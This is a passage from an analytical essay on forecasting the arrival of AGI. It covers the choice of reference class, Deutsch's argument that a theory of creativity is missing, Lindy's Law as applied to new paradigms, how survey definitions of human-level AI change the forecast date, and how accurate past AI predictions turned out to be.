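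Assuming a very high chance of early success can even lower the forecast for later years. Suppose that someone in 1956 gave a 20 per cent chance to AGI being impossible and otherwise followed Laplace's rule. The rule makes early success so likely that 64 years of failure would be strong evidence that AGI is impossible. Davidson calculates that by 2020 this person should have been 92 per cent sure that AGI was impossible, leaving only a 1.6 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. If the first-year chance had been 1 in 100 instead, the failures would have been less surprising, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would have been 6.3 per cent. The effect of giving weight to arguments against AGI therefore depends on the rule, so a forecaster can't choose the two separately.

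### The reference-class problem

Every event belongs to many reference classes, which often suggest very different probabilities. A person might be 40 years old, a mountaineer and a smoker, and an insurer would estimate a different life expectancy from each fact alone. Insurers can reduce the problem by collecting data on people who share all three traits. Nobody can do this for AGI, because it has no past cases and every reference class is a loose analogy.

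Davidson's reviewers suggested several reference classes that he hadn't used. One contained ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Another consisted of the times it took technologies to go from first idea to realisation, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, or computers from Charles Babbage to Turing. Robin Hanson's series of economic revolutions is another candidate. Davidson didn't work out what chance each of the reviewers' classes implied, but the class of ancient ambitions would give a far lower chance than a class of successful research programmes.

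The classes are also vague, because words such as "ambitious" and "transformative" leave room to add or drop cases. Davidson accepts that his judgements may give much the same probability for a slightly easier or harder version of AGI. This is a serious weakness in a forecast, because a slightly easier version could arrive years earlier.

The result therefore depends mostly on the choice of class. Within Davidson's range, moving from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raises the probability of AGI by 2036 about sixfold, and no rule of probability determines which end is right. Conceptual arguments can help with this choice. If Chalmers is right that people could emulate a brain, AGI belongs with feasible technologies and not with the elixir of life. But the estimate of how many years AGI will take still comes from the history of the other technologies in the class, some of which took a decade and others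 more than a century.

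## The case that AGI awaits an idea nobody can date

In choosing his reference classes, Davidson treats AGI as an ambitious project that enough effort will probably complete. David Deutsch thinks researchers have been working on the wrong problem. If he is right, the years they have already spent are little help in estimating how many are left.

### The missing theory

Deutsch explained this view in his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries a shortened version. He was sure that AGI is possible because computation is universal, so he asked why, in his opinion, six decades of research had made no progress towards it. He wrote that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

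Deutsch argues that researchers misunderstand how people come to know things. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people explain why apples fall, or why there are infinitely many prime numbers, by guessing, looking for faults in the guess, and guessing again. They don't extract these explanations from their observations. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is what makes something a person, so an AGI must have it too. But nobody understands this ability well enough to program it, and faster computers don't help without that understanding.

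In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) added an objection to the way developers work. Deutsch argues that every improvement in computer chess since Turing designed a chess program in 1948 has come from confining the search more tightly to moves that are likely to win. That works because checkmate is a fixed goal, whereas someone looking for an explanation may decide halfway through that the original question was a bad one. He concludes that developers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it, which is how they make today's leading systems. Deutsch and Siskin's summary of one of his talks says that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI."

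On this view, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate, because a rising time horizon measures success at tasks that somebody else has chosen and can score, not how near AGI is. Deutsch argued similarly when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a test for a future model. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he answered that nobody can test for AGI as they would test software, and that people show they are general intelligences through their histories, above all by choosing their own motivations. His position is hard to refute, since an AI could pass every test without convincing him, though he expects people to recognize an AGI when they see one.

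The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from "nobody understands creativity" to "nobody can build it yet". Evolution produced creative people without anyone understanding creativity. Deutsch considers evolving AGIs from ape-like programs in a virtual world. He objects that this would be deeply immoral because of the suffering it would cause, and that the programs might get stuck in a culture that suppresses new ideas, but he doesn't show that it would fail. Training a neural network is also a search, and its designers don't fully understand what it finds. To establish that AGI requires a theory of creativity, Deutsch would have to show that no such search can produce creativity before we have that theory.

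### One idea away?

Deutsch gives no date in any of these works. He comes closest in the 2019 essay, where he says that people may achieve digital immortality before AGI.

His 2012 essay nevertheless ends with a concession to those who think AGI is imminent. He finds it plausible that only a single idea is missing, though "it will have to be one of the best ideas ever". He argues that because people can create explanations and apes can't, the instructions for this ability must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, so the missing idea can't be very complicated.

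The two genomes differ at roughly 35 million single letters. At two bits a letter, that comes to about nine megabytes, and most of it probably has nothing to do with thinking. So the instructions could be short, but they would only turn an ape-like brain into a human one, and engineers have never built an ape-like brain. Readers who discussed the essay on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Creative blocks*, also objected that the mother's body may help shape the brain during pregnancy and that culture may supply part of the ability.

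Even if the missing idea is short, it may take a long time to find. Natural selection can be explained in a paragraph, but farmers had bred animals for thousands of years before Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea in 1858. Deutsch's remark is about how much is missing, and a single missing idea might be found next month or in three centuries.

### Can anyone predict a discovery?

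Popper had a general argument that nobody can foresee such ideas. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked the belief that history follows laws from which people can work out its future:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

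He defended the premise about knowledge on logical grounds, arguing that anyone who could work out today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a version of this argument in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is. He describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and in doing so invents the wheel himself, which makes his prediction pointless.

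Both arguments make a convincing case that nobody can predict the content of a discovery, but they don't rule out forecasting its date. MacIntyre's man could have predicted that within ten years somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads, describing the invention by what it does without knowing how it works. Forecasters describe AGI the same way. The theory Deutsch is waiting for may need a radically new concept, but people have had the concept of a machine that thinks as well as a person since at least Turing's time.

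An example from Deutsch's dialogue with Steven Pinker, which Walker hosted, seems to count against this. Deutsch imagines asking people in 1900 what knowledge would be needed to generate as much electricity as anyone wanted in 2000. Nobody would have mentioned the uranium atom. A machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power, and he believes every restricted line of research eventually reaches a dead end like this. But someone in 1900 could still have forecast how much electricity the world would generate, perhaps quite accurately, because a shortage of one source encourages people to look for others. Similarly, Moore's Law held for decades although Moore couldn't have described the chips of 2000.

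Popper's argument is a problem for anyone who claims to know how far away AGI is. A forecaster who says that AGI needs two more ideas must know something about those ideas, or she couldn't count them. The less she knows about what is missing, the less she can say about how much work remains, even if she has measured the speed of research well. She then has to rely on statistics about how long other discoveries took.

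It also leaves her with no reason to prefer a late date. *AGI isn't close*, an essay written for a prize competition on AI forecasting, draws on Popper and Deutsch and dismisses common fears about AGI as prophecy. But its title is also a forecast, and if nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge, nobody can know that the crucial idea will stay undiscovered for the next twenty years.

### Grind and insight

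Some discoveries are much easier to predict than others. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish achievements that require grind from those that require insight. Grind means applying work and resources to a problem with good reason to think that they will solve it. Insight means a new and unexpected idea, which hard work alone can't guarantee. Managers often predict the length of projects quite well, at least when they aren't running the project themselves. But nobody knows how to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

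Most forecasts based on Moore's Law assume that AGI needs only grind once computers are powerful enough, whereas Deutsch assumes that it needs insight. Armstrong and colleagues treat the distinction as a matter of degree, and they think brain emulation is one of the few routes for which anyone has argued convincingly that grind would be enough.

A small calculation shows why it is a matter of degree. Suppose a project consists of 100 small problems, tackled one after another. Each takes a tenth of a year on average, and the chance of solving it on any given day is the same however long it has already taken. The whole project then takes ten years on average, with a typical error of only one year either way, because the short and long waits mostly cancel out. If the project is instead one big problem of the same kind, also with an average wait of ten years, the typical error is ten years.

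Grind can consist of insights, provided they are small and numerous. Moore's Law was probably so smooth because thousands of engineers were having modest ideas all the time. The more the missing work on AGI is of this kind, the more predictable its date is. If a single great idea is missing, as Deutsch suspects, the date is about as unpredictable as it could be, but early success is also more likely. The single big problem has about a 10 per cent chance of being solved in its first year, while the 100 small ones have practically no chance of all being solved by then.

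Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularised the term AGI, answered Deutsch in 2012 in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He agreed that AGI is possible but denied that philosophy was holding it up. He blamed weak hardware, scarce funding and the difficulty of making many separate components work together, which are mostly problems that call for sustained effort. LessWrong readers similarly complained that AI lacked engineering, in particular better methods of search and learning.

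Developments since 2012 fit Goertzel's view better than Deutsch's, though not perfectly. Hardware and funding have grown enormously, and AI systems have gained abilities that almost nobody expected so soon, without any agreed theory of creativity. But the gains came largely from training one general kind of network on more data, and much less from joining up many specialised parts, the step Goertzel had considered the central difficulty. Deutsch can still maintain that none of these abilities is the one that matters.

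### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematics has the best records of how long insight takes. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written by Bergal for the research group AI Impacts, describes a list of conjectures that the group took from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The group estimated the share still unsolved after any given number of years, using a statistical method that includes conjectures nobody has solved yet. The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of the conjectures are settled within 117 years, half of the rest within another 117, and so on.

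Davidson used these data for his least informative reference class, but they are more useful for checking what can be predicted about insight. On this curve, an open conjecture has about a 6 per cent chance of being solved in the next ten years. The middle half of all waits runs from 49 to 234 years, so a forecast for any one conjecture is close to useless for planning. Someone who follows 100 conjectures can forecast much better. She should expect about six to be solved in a decade, and will usually see between three and nine, although she won't know which ones or what the proofs will look like. Popper's argument doesn't rule out her forecast, because the forecast contains no undiscovered mathematics.

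Bergal warns that the sample is biased. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the half-life look too short. They may also remember conjectures because they were hard, which would make the half-life look too long. There is little data on very long waits. The forecast is reliable only for a large group of conjectures, and AGI is like a single one.

The record may already be out of date, because it reflects a time when people did the mathematics. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed more than 1,000 problems. In 2026 Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve one of them, using a strategy that Nature reports surprised specialists. On 1 August OpenAI announced that its Astra model, then unreleased, had made ten further mathematical advances, including solutions to three more Erdős problems. According to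 Quanta Magazine (2026), many mathematicians describe such results as a phase transition in what AI can do in their field.

If AI made every conjecture ten times as likely to be resolved in a given year, the half-life would drop to about 12 years, and the middle half of waits would run from 5 to 23 years. Insight would then start to look more like grind, since people could buy more of it with computing power. But reports of solved problems don't show how many attempts failed, so nobody can use them to work out how much AI actually raises the chance of a solution.

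Deutsch could reply that Erdős stated his problems clearly and that mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, whereas nobody has specified what a theory of how minds create explanations must do. This distinction is fair, but it supports a narrower claim than his original one. He wrote in 2019 that confining a program's search is the opposite of creativity, and a trained system has now found a route that experts in the subject had missed. He needs to say which kinds of new idea such systems still can't produce, and why.

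### Language models and the next paradigm

The most common version of this argument today is less philosophical. People argue that large language models will never become AGI, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that AGI is therefore far off.

The best-known supporters of the premise are Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from its training text. He wants systems that learn a model of how the world behaves and use it to predict the results of their actions. Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable on cases that differ too much from their training examples. He would combine them with explicit symbols and rules, which apply to new cases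 as readily as to old ones.

Many researchers doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce AGI. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 per cent of respondents thought this was unlikely or very unlikely.

That figure is easy to misuse because it is a share of people, not a probability. Someone who gave scaling a 30 per cent chance could have answered "unlikely", and so could someone who gave it 1 per cent. Respondents may also have disagreed about what counts as a current approach. Developers had begun to let models reason at length only a few months earlier, and one respondent might have seen that as more scaling and another as something new. Above all, the question did not include a date, so a respondent could doubt that scaling would be enough and still expect AGI by 2032 because she expected somebody to find what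 was missing.

### Why "so" doesn't follow

Scott Alexander's reply centres on this last point. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he grants for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, then asks how new a paradigm AGI would need.

Alexander arranges the history of AI as a family tree. Neural networks go back to the 1950s, networks with several layers to 1967, modern deep learning to about 2010, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to 2017. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. He reads LeCun as thinking that the first AGIs may still be deep learning systems, so the missing advance would be about as large as the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which suggests an advance about as large as deep learning itself.

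Alexander then applies Lindy's Law to these dates. The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years. For an advance on the scale of deep learning, it is sixteen. The chance that the advance has arrived reaches 25 per cent after three years for one like the transformer and after a little over five for one like deep learning. Those 25 per cent points fall in the late 2020s and early 2030s, about when people who expect language models to be enough think AGI will arrive.

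Alexander answers two objections. One is that the easy ideas have already been found, so the next will take longer. He replies that growing numbers of researchers have usually made up for this, that AI has gained researchers at an extraordinary pace, and that AI systems will soon help. The other objection is that a new idea takes years to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, for example, but Alexander thinks developers used most of that time to build up computing power, which they now have and could quickly apply to a better method.

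He is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a forecaster is sure that language models will become AGI and gives them a 50 per cent chance of doing so within five years. The sceptics then persuade her that language models have only a 25 per cent chance of ever becoming AGI, and that otherwise AGI needs one more transformer-sized idea and two years to develop it. If she gives this second route a 25 per cent chance of producing AGI within five years, her overall probability falls to 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.25, or 31 per cent. The sceptics have lowered her forecast considerably, but a 31 per cent chance within five years hardly justifies calling AGI "far off".

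### How much weight the three years can bear

Lindy's Law supports the sceptics' case for a long wait as much as it supports a short one. It gives a 25 per cent chance of another advance like the transformer within three years, and the same chance that the wait will exceed 27 years. For an advance like deep learning, it gives a 25 per cent chance of a wait of more than 48 years, until after 2074. Alexander calls the rule a useful upper bound because he expects research to go faster than it implies, but he bases that expectation on his view of the field, not on the rule itself.

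His own list includes one such wait. In 1976, nine years after the date he gives for networks with several layers, the rule would have produced the same forecast as in 2026: a 25 per cent chance of an equal advance within three years, and an even chance within nine. The next advance on the list, modern deep learning, came 34 years after 1976. The rule would have given a 21 per cent chance of a wait at least that long, so it wasn't wrong, but anyone who had planned for an advance within three years would have been badly misled.

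The answer also depends on which year we count from. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, but researchers popularised backpropagation, the method still used to train deep networks, in 1986. Counting from 1986 makes the approach 40 years old and moves the 25 per cent point from about five years to thirteen.

A more serious gap is that an advance as important as the transformer might not produce AGI. Alexander's list contains only ideas that led to today's language models, and each left more to be done. If AGI needs two independent advances of that size, and people have been looking for both since 2017, the chance of finding both within three years is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 per cent. The time needed for an even chance rises from nine years to about 22. The forecaster's 31 per cent would fall to 17. Nobody knows how many advances are missing, for the reason Popper gave.

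The mathematical conjectures suggest a much longer wait, with a 25 per cent chance of success only after 49 years. This could still be consistent with Alexander's estimate, because proving a conjecture means reaching one particular goal, whereas several different ideas might each take AI beyond language models. If 13 independent ideas would do, each as hard to find as the proof of a typical conjecture, the median wait for the first would be a thirteenth of the 117-year median for a single conjecture, or nine years, the same as Alexander's. People who disagree about when the next paradigm will arrive may therefore be disagreeing about how many ideas could produce it.

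Alexander also argues, without using Lindy's Law, that AI companies have little reason to risk money on a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. If the improvement stops, he says, they will spend a few months trying existing proposals, find one that works, and resume progress. This argument weakens his use of Lindy's Law. If companies aren't seriously looking for an alternative yet, the nine years since 2017 reflect how long language models have been profitable more than how hard their successor is to find. And if language models do stall, forecasters lose much of their evidence that AGI is near, because most of it consists of what those models can do.

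The plan to try out existing proposals also assumes that somebody has already had the right idea. That is reasonable if the missing piece is a better network design, since researchers publish those constantly. But if Deutsch is right, finding the idea is the problem still to be solved. He doesn't think AGI will develop out of deep learning, because he regards a program trained to meet an objective as the wrong kind of thing from the start. Progress on language models would then bring AGI no closer, and AI systems that speed up research might only speed up the wrong research. On that view, Alexander should start counting no later than 1956, which moves the 25 per cent point from about 2029 to about 2050.

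## How much the date depends on what counts as human-level

Carla's threshold in the invented example was an amount of computing power. Most surveys instead define the threshold by describing what machines must be able to do, and people can give dates decades apart for two descriptions that seem to mean nearly the same thing.

### Tasks and occupations

The best-known example comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, from 2023. AI Impacts asked one random group of researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked another group about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more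 cheaply. The researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of being feasible by 2047, and full automation of labour an even chance by 2116, 69 years later.

The fourth survey ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Its dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, so the gap had shrunk to 56 years. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and the survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

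An occupation seems to be just a set of tasks. A surgeon examines patients, operates on them and explains the risks, and machines that can do every task can do all of these. Coordinating them may be a further skill, but then it is another task that the first definition also covers. Full automation of labour should therefore be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results, asks whether researchers really expect machines to do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two human generations before every job can be automated.

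Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who were asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. They may also have pictured physical work more readily, or answered as if they had been asked when employers would adopt the machines. Both questions asked when automation would be feasible, not when it would be adopted, but this is easy to miss. Even Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring machines to be deployed in the economy.

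Recent experience at AI companies shows why people might separate the two ideas. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase as of November 2026. Anthropic still employs engineers, who decide what to build and check the results. Someone who thinks of "tasks" as work like writing code will expect machines to master tasks long before they can replace a programmer. This explains the researchers' answers, but the answers are still inconsistent, because deciding what to build is also a task.

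The analysis shows that the two dates can't both be right, but it doesn't show which is wrong. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools both sets of answers from 2023, makes some other changes of method, and gets a median of 2073. This is a reasonable compromise if both questions are equally informative. The later date deserves more weight if the people asked about tasks hadn't thought hard enough about what "every task" includes, and the earlier date does if the people asked about occupations were really predicting adoption.

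Some of the variation comes from how the question is asked, not from how human-level is defined. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked half the researchers for the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50 per cent, and the other half for the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 or 50 years. The median wait was 17 years with the first question and 34 with the second, though both asked about the same event.

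### Exams, robots and top professionals

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the same community predicts when two kinds of AI will arrive. A "weakly general" AI must pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam and learn to play the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The "first general AI system" must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve hard programming problems and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

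On 26 July 2026, the two median dates were August 2028 and October 2032, about four years apart. On another day that year, they were 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, just over three years apart. An older version of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gives October 2027 and July 2032, nearly five years apart.

These gaps are much smaller than the one in the surveys, partly because Metaculus forecasters expect fast progress. If AI capabilities double every four months, a gap of 38 months is about nine and a half doublings. At Moore's two years per doubling, the same number of doublings would take 19 years. Changing the definition therefore moves the date much further for someone who expects slow progress, just as an error in Cotra's threshold did.

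The Forecasting Research Institute uses a more demanding definition than either of these. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026 the institute asked experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely it was that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert said 80 per cent and gave 2050 as the median year if it happened. The superforecasters also said 80 per cent and gave 2047.

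The figure of 2050 leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The experts' conditional probability reaches 75 per cent in 2065, which makes the overall chance 60 per cent by then. An even chance therefore falls around 2057. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from two separate questions.

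Respondents to a survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project calls this "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), an abbreviation AI Impacts uses for its own, broader definition.

| Forecast | What machines must do | Physical work | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
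| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass four kinds of test | No | 2027 or 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, human-level machine intelligence | Beat people at every cognitive task | No | 2030 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Pass harder tests and assemble a model car | Yes | 2030 to 2032 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Do every task better and more cheaply | Yes, as worded | 2042 |
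| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Beat top professionals at 90 per cent of tasks in every non-physical occupation | No | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Do every occupation better and more cheaply | Yes, as worded | 2098 |

Stricter definitions don't always get later dates. High-level machine intelligence covers every task, including physical ones, and has to cost less than a person, so in most respects it is harder to reach than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI. Yet its date is eight years earlier. The institute asked different people, and it asked when most of its panel would recognise AGI, which could be some time after AGI becomes feasible. The effect of a definition is clear only when similar people forecast both versions, as in the two AI Impacts questions or the two on Metaculus.

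### Has AGI already arrived?

Under a loose enough definition of human-level, AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might begin the era of AGI, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small games whose rules players have to discover. People can solve every game, but the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March.

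The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the software the foundation uses to compare different companies' models. It scored 99.9 per cent when the software also let it use OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the test. The foundation replied that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

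The near-perfect score is consistent with the foundation's caution. If AGI has to match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, a system that fails at a broad class of simple games isn't AGI, but one that succeeds at them may still fail at something else. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a system is AGI. The choice between the two scores also depends partly on what counts as the system. Someone who includes OpenAI's memory features will say that it has matched people on this test, while someone who wants to know what the model can do with the same help as its rivals will say that it hasn't.

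The argument that AGI already exists predates Astra. In their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already general because they could discuss almost any topic, do many kinds of work and take on new tasks from instructions alone. The essay compares them with ENIAC, a 1945 machine considered the first general-purpose electronic computer even though later ones do far more. On this view, generality depends on how wide a range of things a model can do, so a model can be general even if it often makes mistakes.

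Gary Marcus disputed within days that Astra was AGI. He complains that neural networks fail on unfamiliar cases, so he treats reliability on those cases as part of general intelligence. Deutsch would look for a system that chooses its own motivations. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could accept that today's models lack both and still call them AGI. To that extent, the two sides disagree only about what "AGI" means. But Marcus's claim about unfamiliar cases is also partly factual, because anyone can check how often a particular model fails on them.

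In a small poll from October 2026, researchers disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive, even though they were given a definition. Cybernews asked 103 of them about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent thought such a system already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years, and 3.9 per cent thought nobody could build it. The definition doesn't specify how wide a "wide range" is, so some of the 22.3 per cent may have set a lower standard than other respondents.

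In the same poll, 52.4 per cent of respondents said that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66 per cent thought it existed or would exist within five years, at least 18 per cent must have held both views. This fits Scott Alexander's point that needing a new idea doesn't mean AGI is distant.

### Fisher and Severini's thesis

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), of Georgetown University's government department, argue that the main disputes about AI's future are philosophical disagreements about the history of technology more than technical disagreements about AI. If they are right, forecasters who agreed on a definition of human-level AI would still disagree about when it will arrive.

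They describe two camps. The "transformationalists" largely take it for granted that AGI could come soon and change society, while the "sceptics" doubt this for various reasons. Each camp has a strong form and a weak one. Ray Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist because he thinks the outcome is inevitable, and Nick Bostrom is a weak one because he thinks it is only likely. Strong sceptics say that nobody can usefully predict technology over the long run. Weak sceptics are willing to predict it but expect slower growth.

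According to Fisher and Severini, the camps give different answers to three questions, none of which science can settle by proof:

- Can anything non-biological be intelligent, and could people tell if it was?
- How long a stretch of history should a forecaster use, and how far ahead should the forecast reach?
- Will technology grow exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate?

The first question mostly stops affecting the date once forecasters define AGI by what it does. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program isn't enough for a computer to understand anything. He could still have accepted that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, because that definition doesn't mention understanding. Fisher and Severini also raise the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out the facts that matter in a situation without first considering all those that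 don't. If machines can't solve it, they will fail at some tasks, so this part of the question affects the date under any definition. But people can test it, because it concerns what machines can do.

The second question matters a great deal to Kurzweil, who traces his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang, and to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead. It matters less to someone who extends METR's time horizons by seven doublings, because that person has to assume only that a trend of a few years will last a few more.

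### Exponentials and S-curves

The third question concerns the rate. Fisher and Severini's main example is a long argument between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil thinks each technology levels off but the next one takes over, so overall growth stays exponential. Modis thinks all competitive growth eventually meets a limit and follows an S-curve, which starts like an exponential and then flattens. Kurzweil has said they disagree only about how long the flattening will take.

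Early data can't easily show whether growth is exponential or will level off in an S-curve. A standard S-curve falls below pure exponential growth by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the gap is only 1 per cent, far too small to see in measurements as rough as METR's. A forecaster has to judge where the ceiling probably lies from experience with other technologies, so Fisher and Severini are right that forecasts depend partly on views about history.

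The effect on the date depends on where the threshold for AGI lies relative to the ceiling. If the threshold is a fraction *f* of the ceiling, the S-curve reaches it later than the exponential by

delay in doublings = log₂ (1 ÷ (1 − f))

If the threshold is half the ceiling, the S-curve reaches it one doubling later than the exponential, or four months later at the fast recent pace. At 90 per cent of the ceiling, the delay is 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. If the threshold is above the ceiling, the S-curve never reaches it. Kurzweil and Modis could disagree completely about the shape of history and still give nearly the same date for AGI under an undemanding definition. A strict definition puts the threshold closer to any ceiling, which makes their disagreement matter much more.

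The formula also counts against Fisher and Severini's conclusion that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must argue that technology will keep growing exponentially. AGI is a finite level of ability, so growth only has to last long enough to reach it. A few more years of rapid growth followed by permanent stagnation might be enough. People who confidently expect AGI to be far off also need a view about future growth, so the transformationalists aren't the only ones who have to argue for theirs.

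Some of the evidence that Fisher and Severini cite is also more ordinary than their thesis suggests. They mention research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If that applied to AI, research effort would have to double every 13 years to keep progress steady. At the growth rate Davidson estimated, AI research doubles in less than seven years. People can dispute both figures, but the dispute would be about measurement. Modis's ceilings can also be checked against data. In 2005 he expected US internet use to level off at about 72 per cent, and it has since passed 90 per cent.

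### Disagreements that a shared definition leaves

The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists all used the same precise definition of AGI. Supposing that AGI comes this century, the experts' median answers still gave a 25 per cent chance of it arriving by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Differing definitions can't explain that 26-year range, although panellists may differ about how quickly their colleagues would recognise AGI.

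Other forecasts don't use the word. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Both groups answered the same question, so the difference probably comes from how much each expects AI to speed up its own development and how often each thinks such sudden accelerations happen.

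Better short-term evidence hasn't yet brought together those who expect AGI soon and those who expect it later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted the events of 2025 about equally well. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil have similarly disagreed by decades about when AGI will arrive, but much less about next year's test scores.

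Their disagreement is partly factual, since like Kokotajlo and Erdil's it depends on what automated researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips. Until somebody measures that, each has to decide which past cases resemble it. Comparing automated research with earlier technologies, which ran into one bottleneck after another, suggests a long wait, but those cases will carry little weight for someone who thinks no earlier technology could improve itself this way. Fisher and Severini's thesis fits this part of the dispute best, and a more exact definition of AGI would not resolve it.

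## How past conceptual and trend-based predictions turned out

A forecaster who can't measure what automated researchers would achieve still has to decide whose reasoning to trust. One way is to check how accurate earlier forecasts were.

### Ninety-five dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala analysed these dates in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median estimate from a group of experts. If someone had given a date only for AI weaker or stronger than human level, he used that date unchanged.

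The dates disagree widely. Even without the seven that fall after 2100, their standard deviation is 26 years, and gaps of fifty years between predictions are common. But in 34 of the 95 cases, the predictor expected AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. A popular explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove the prediction wrong during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the idea that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictors whose lifespan they could estimate, only 12 had chosen a date within five years of their own expected death.

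Fifteen of the 95 predicted dates had already passed without AI, and those failed predictions had put AI about as far in the future as the others did. This record is weaker evidence against the predictors than it seems, because until AGI arrives, a dated forecast can fail only by being too early. Forecasts that set the date too late can't yet appear among the failures, even if the reasoning behind them was worse.

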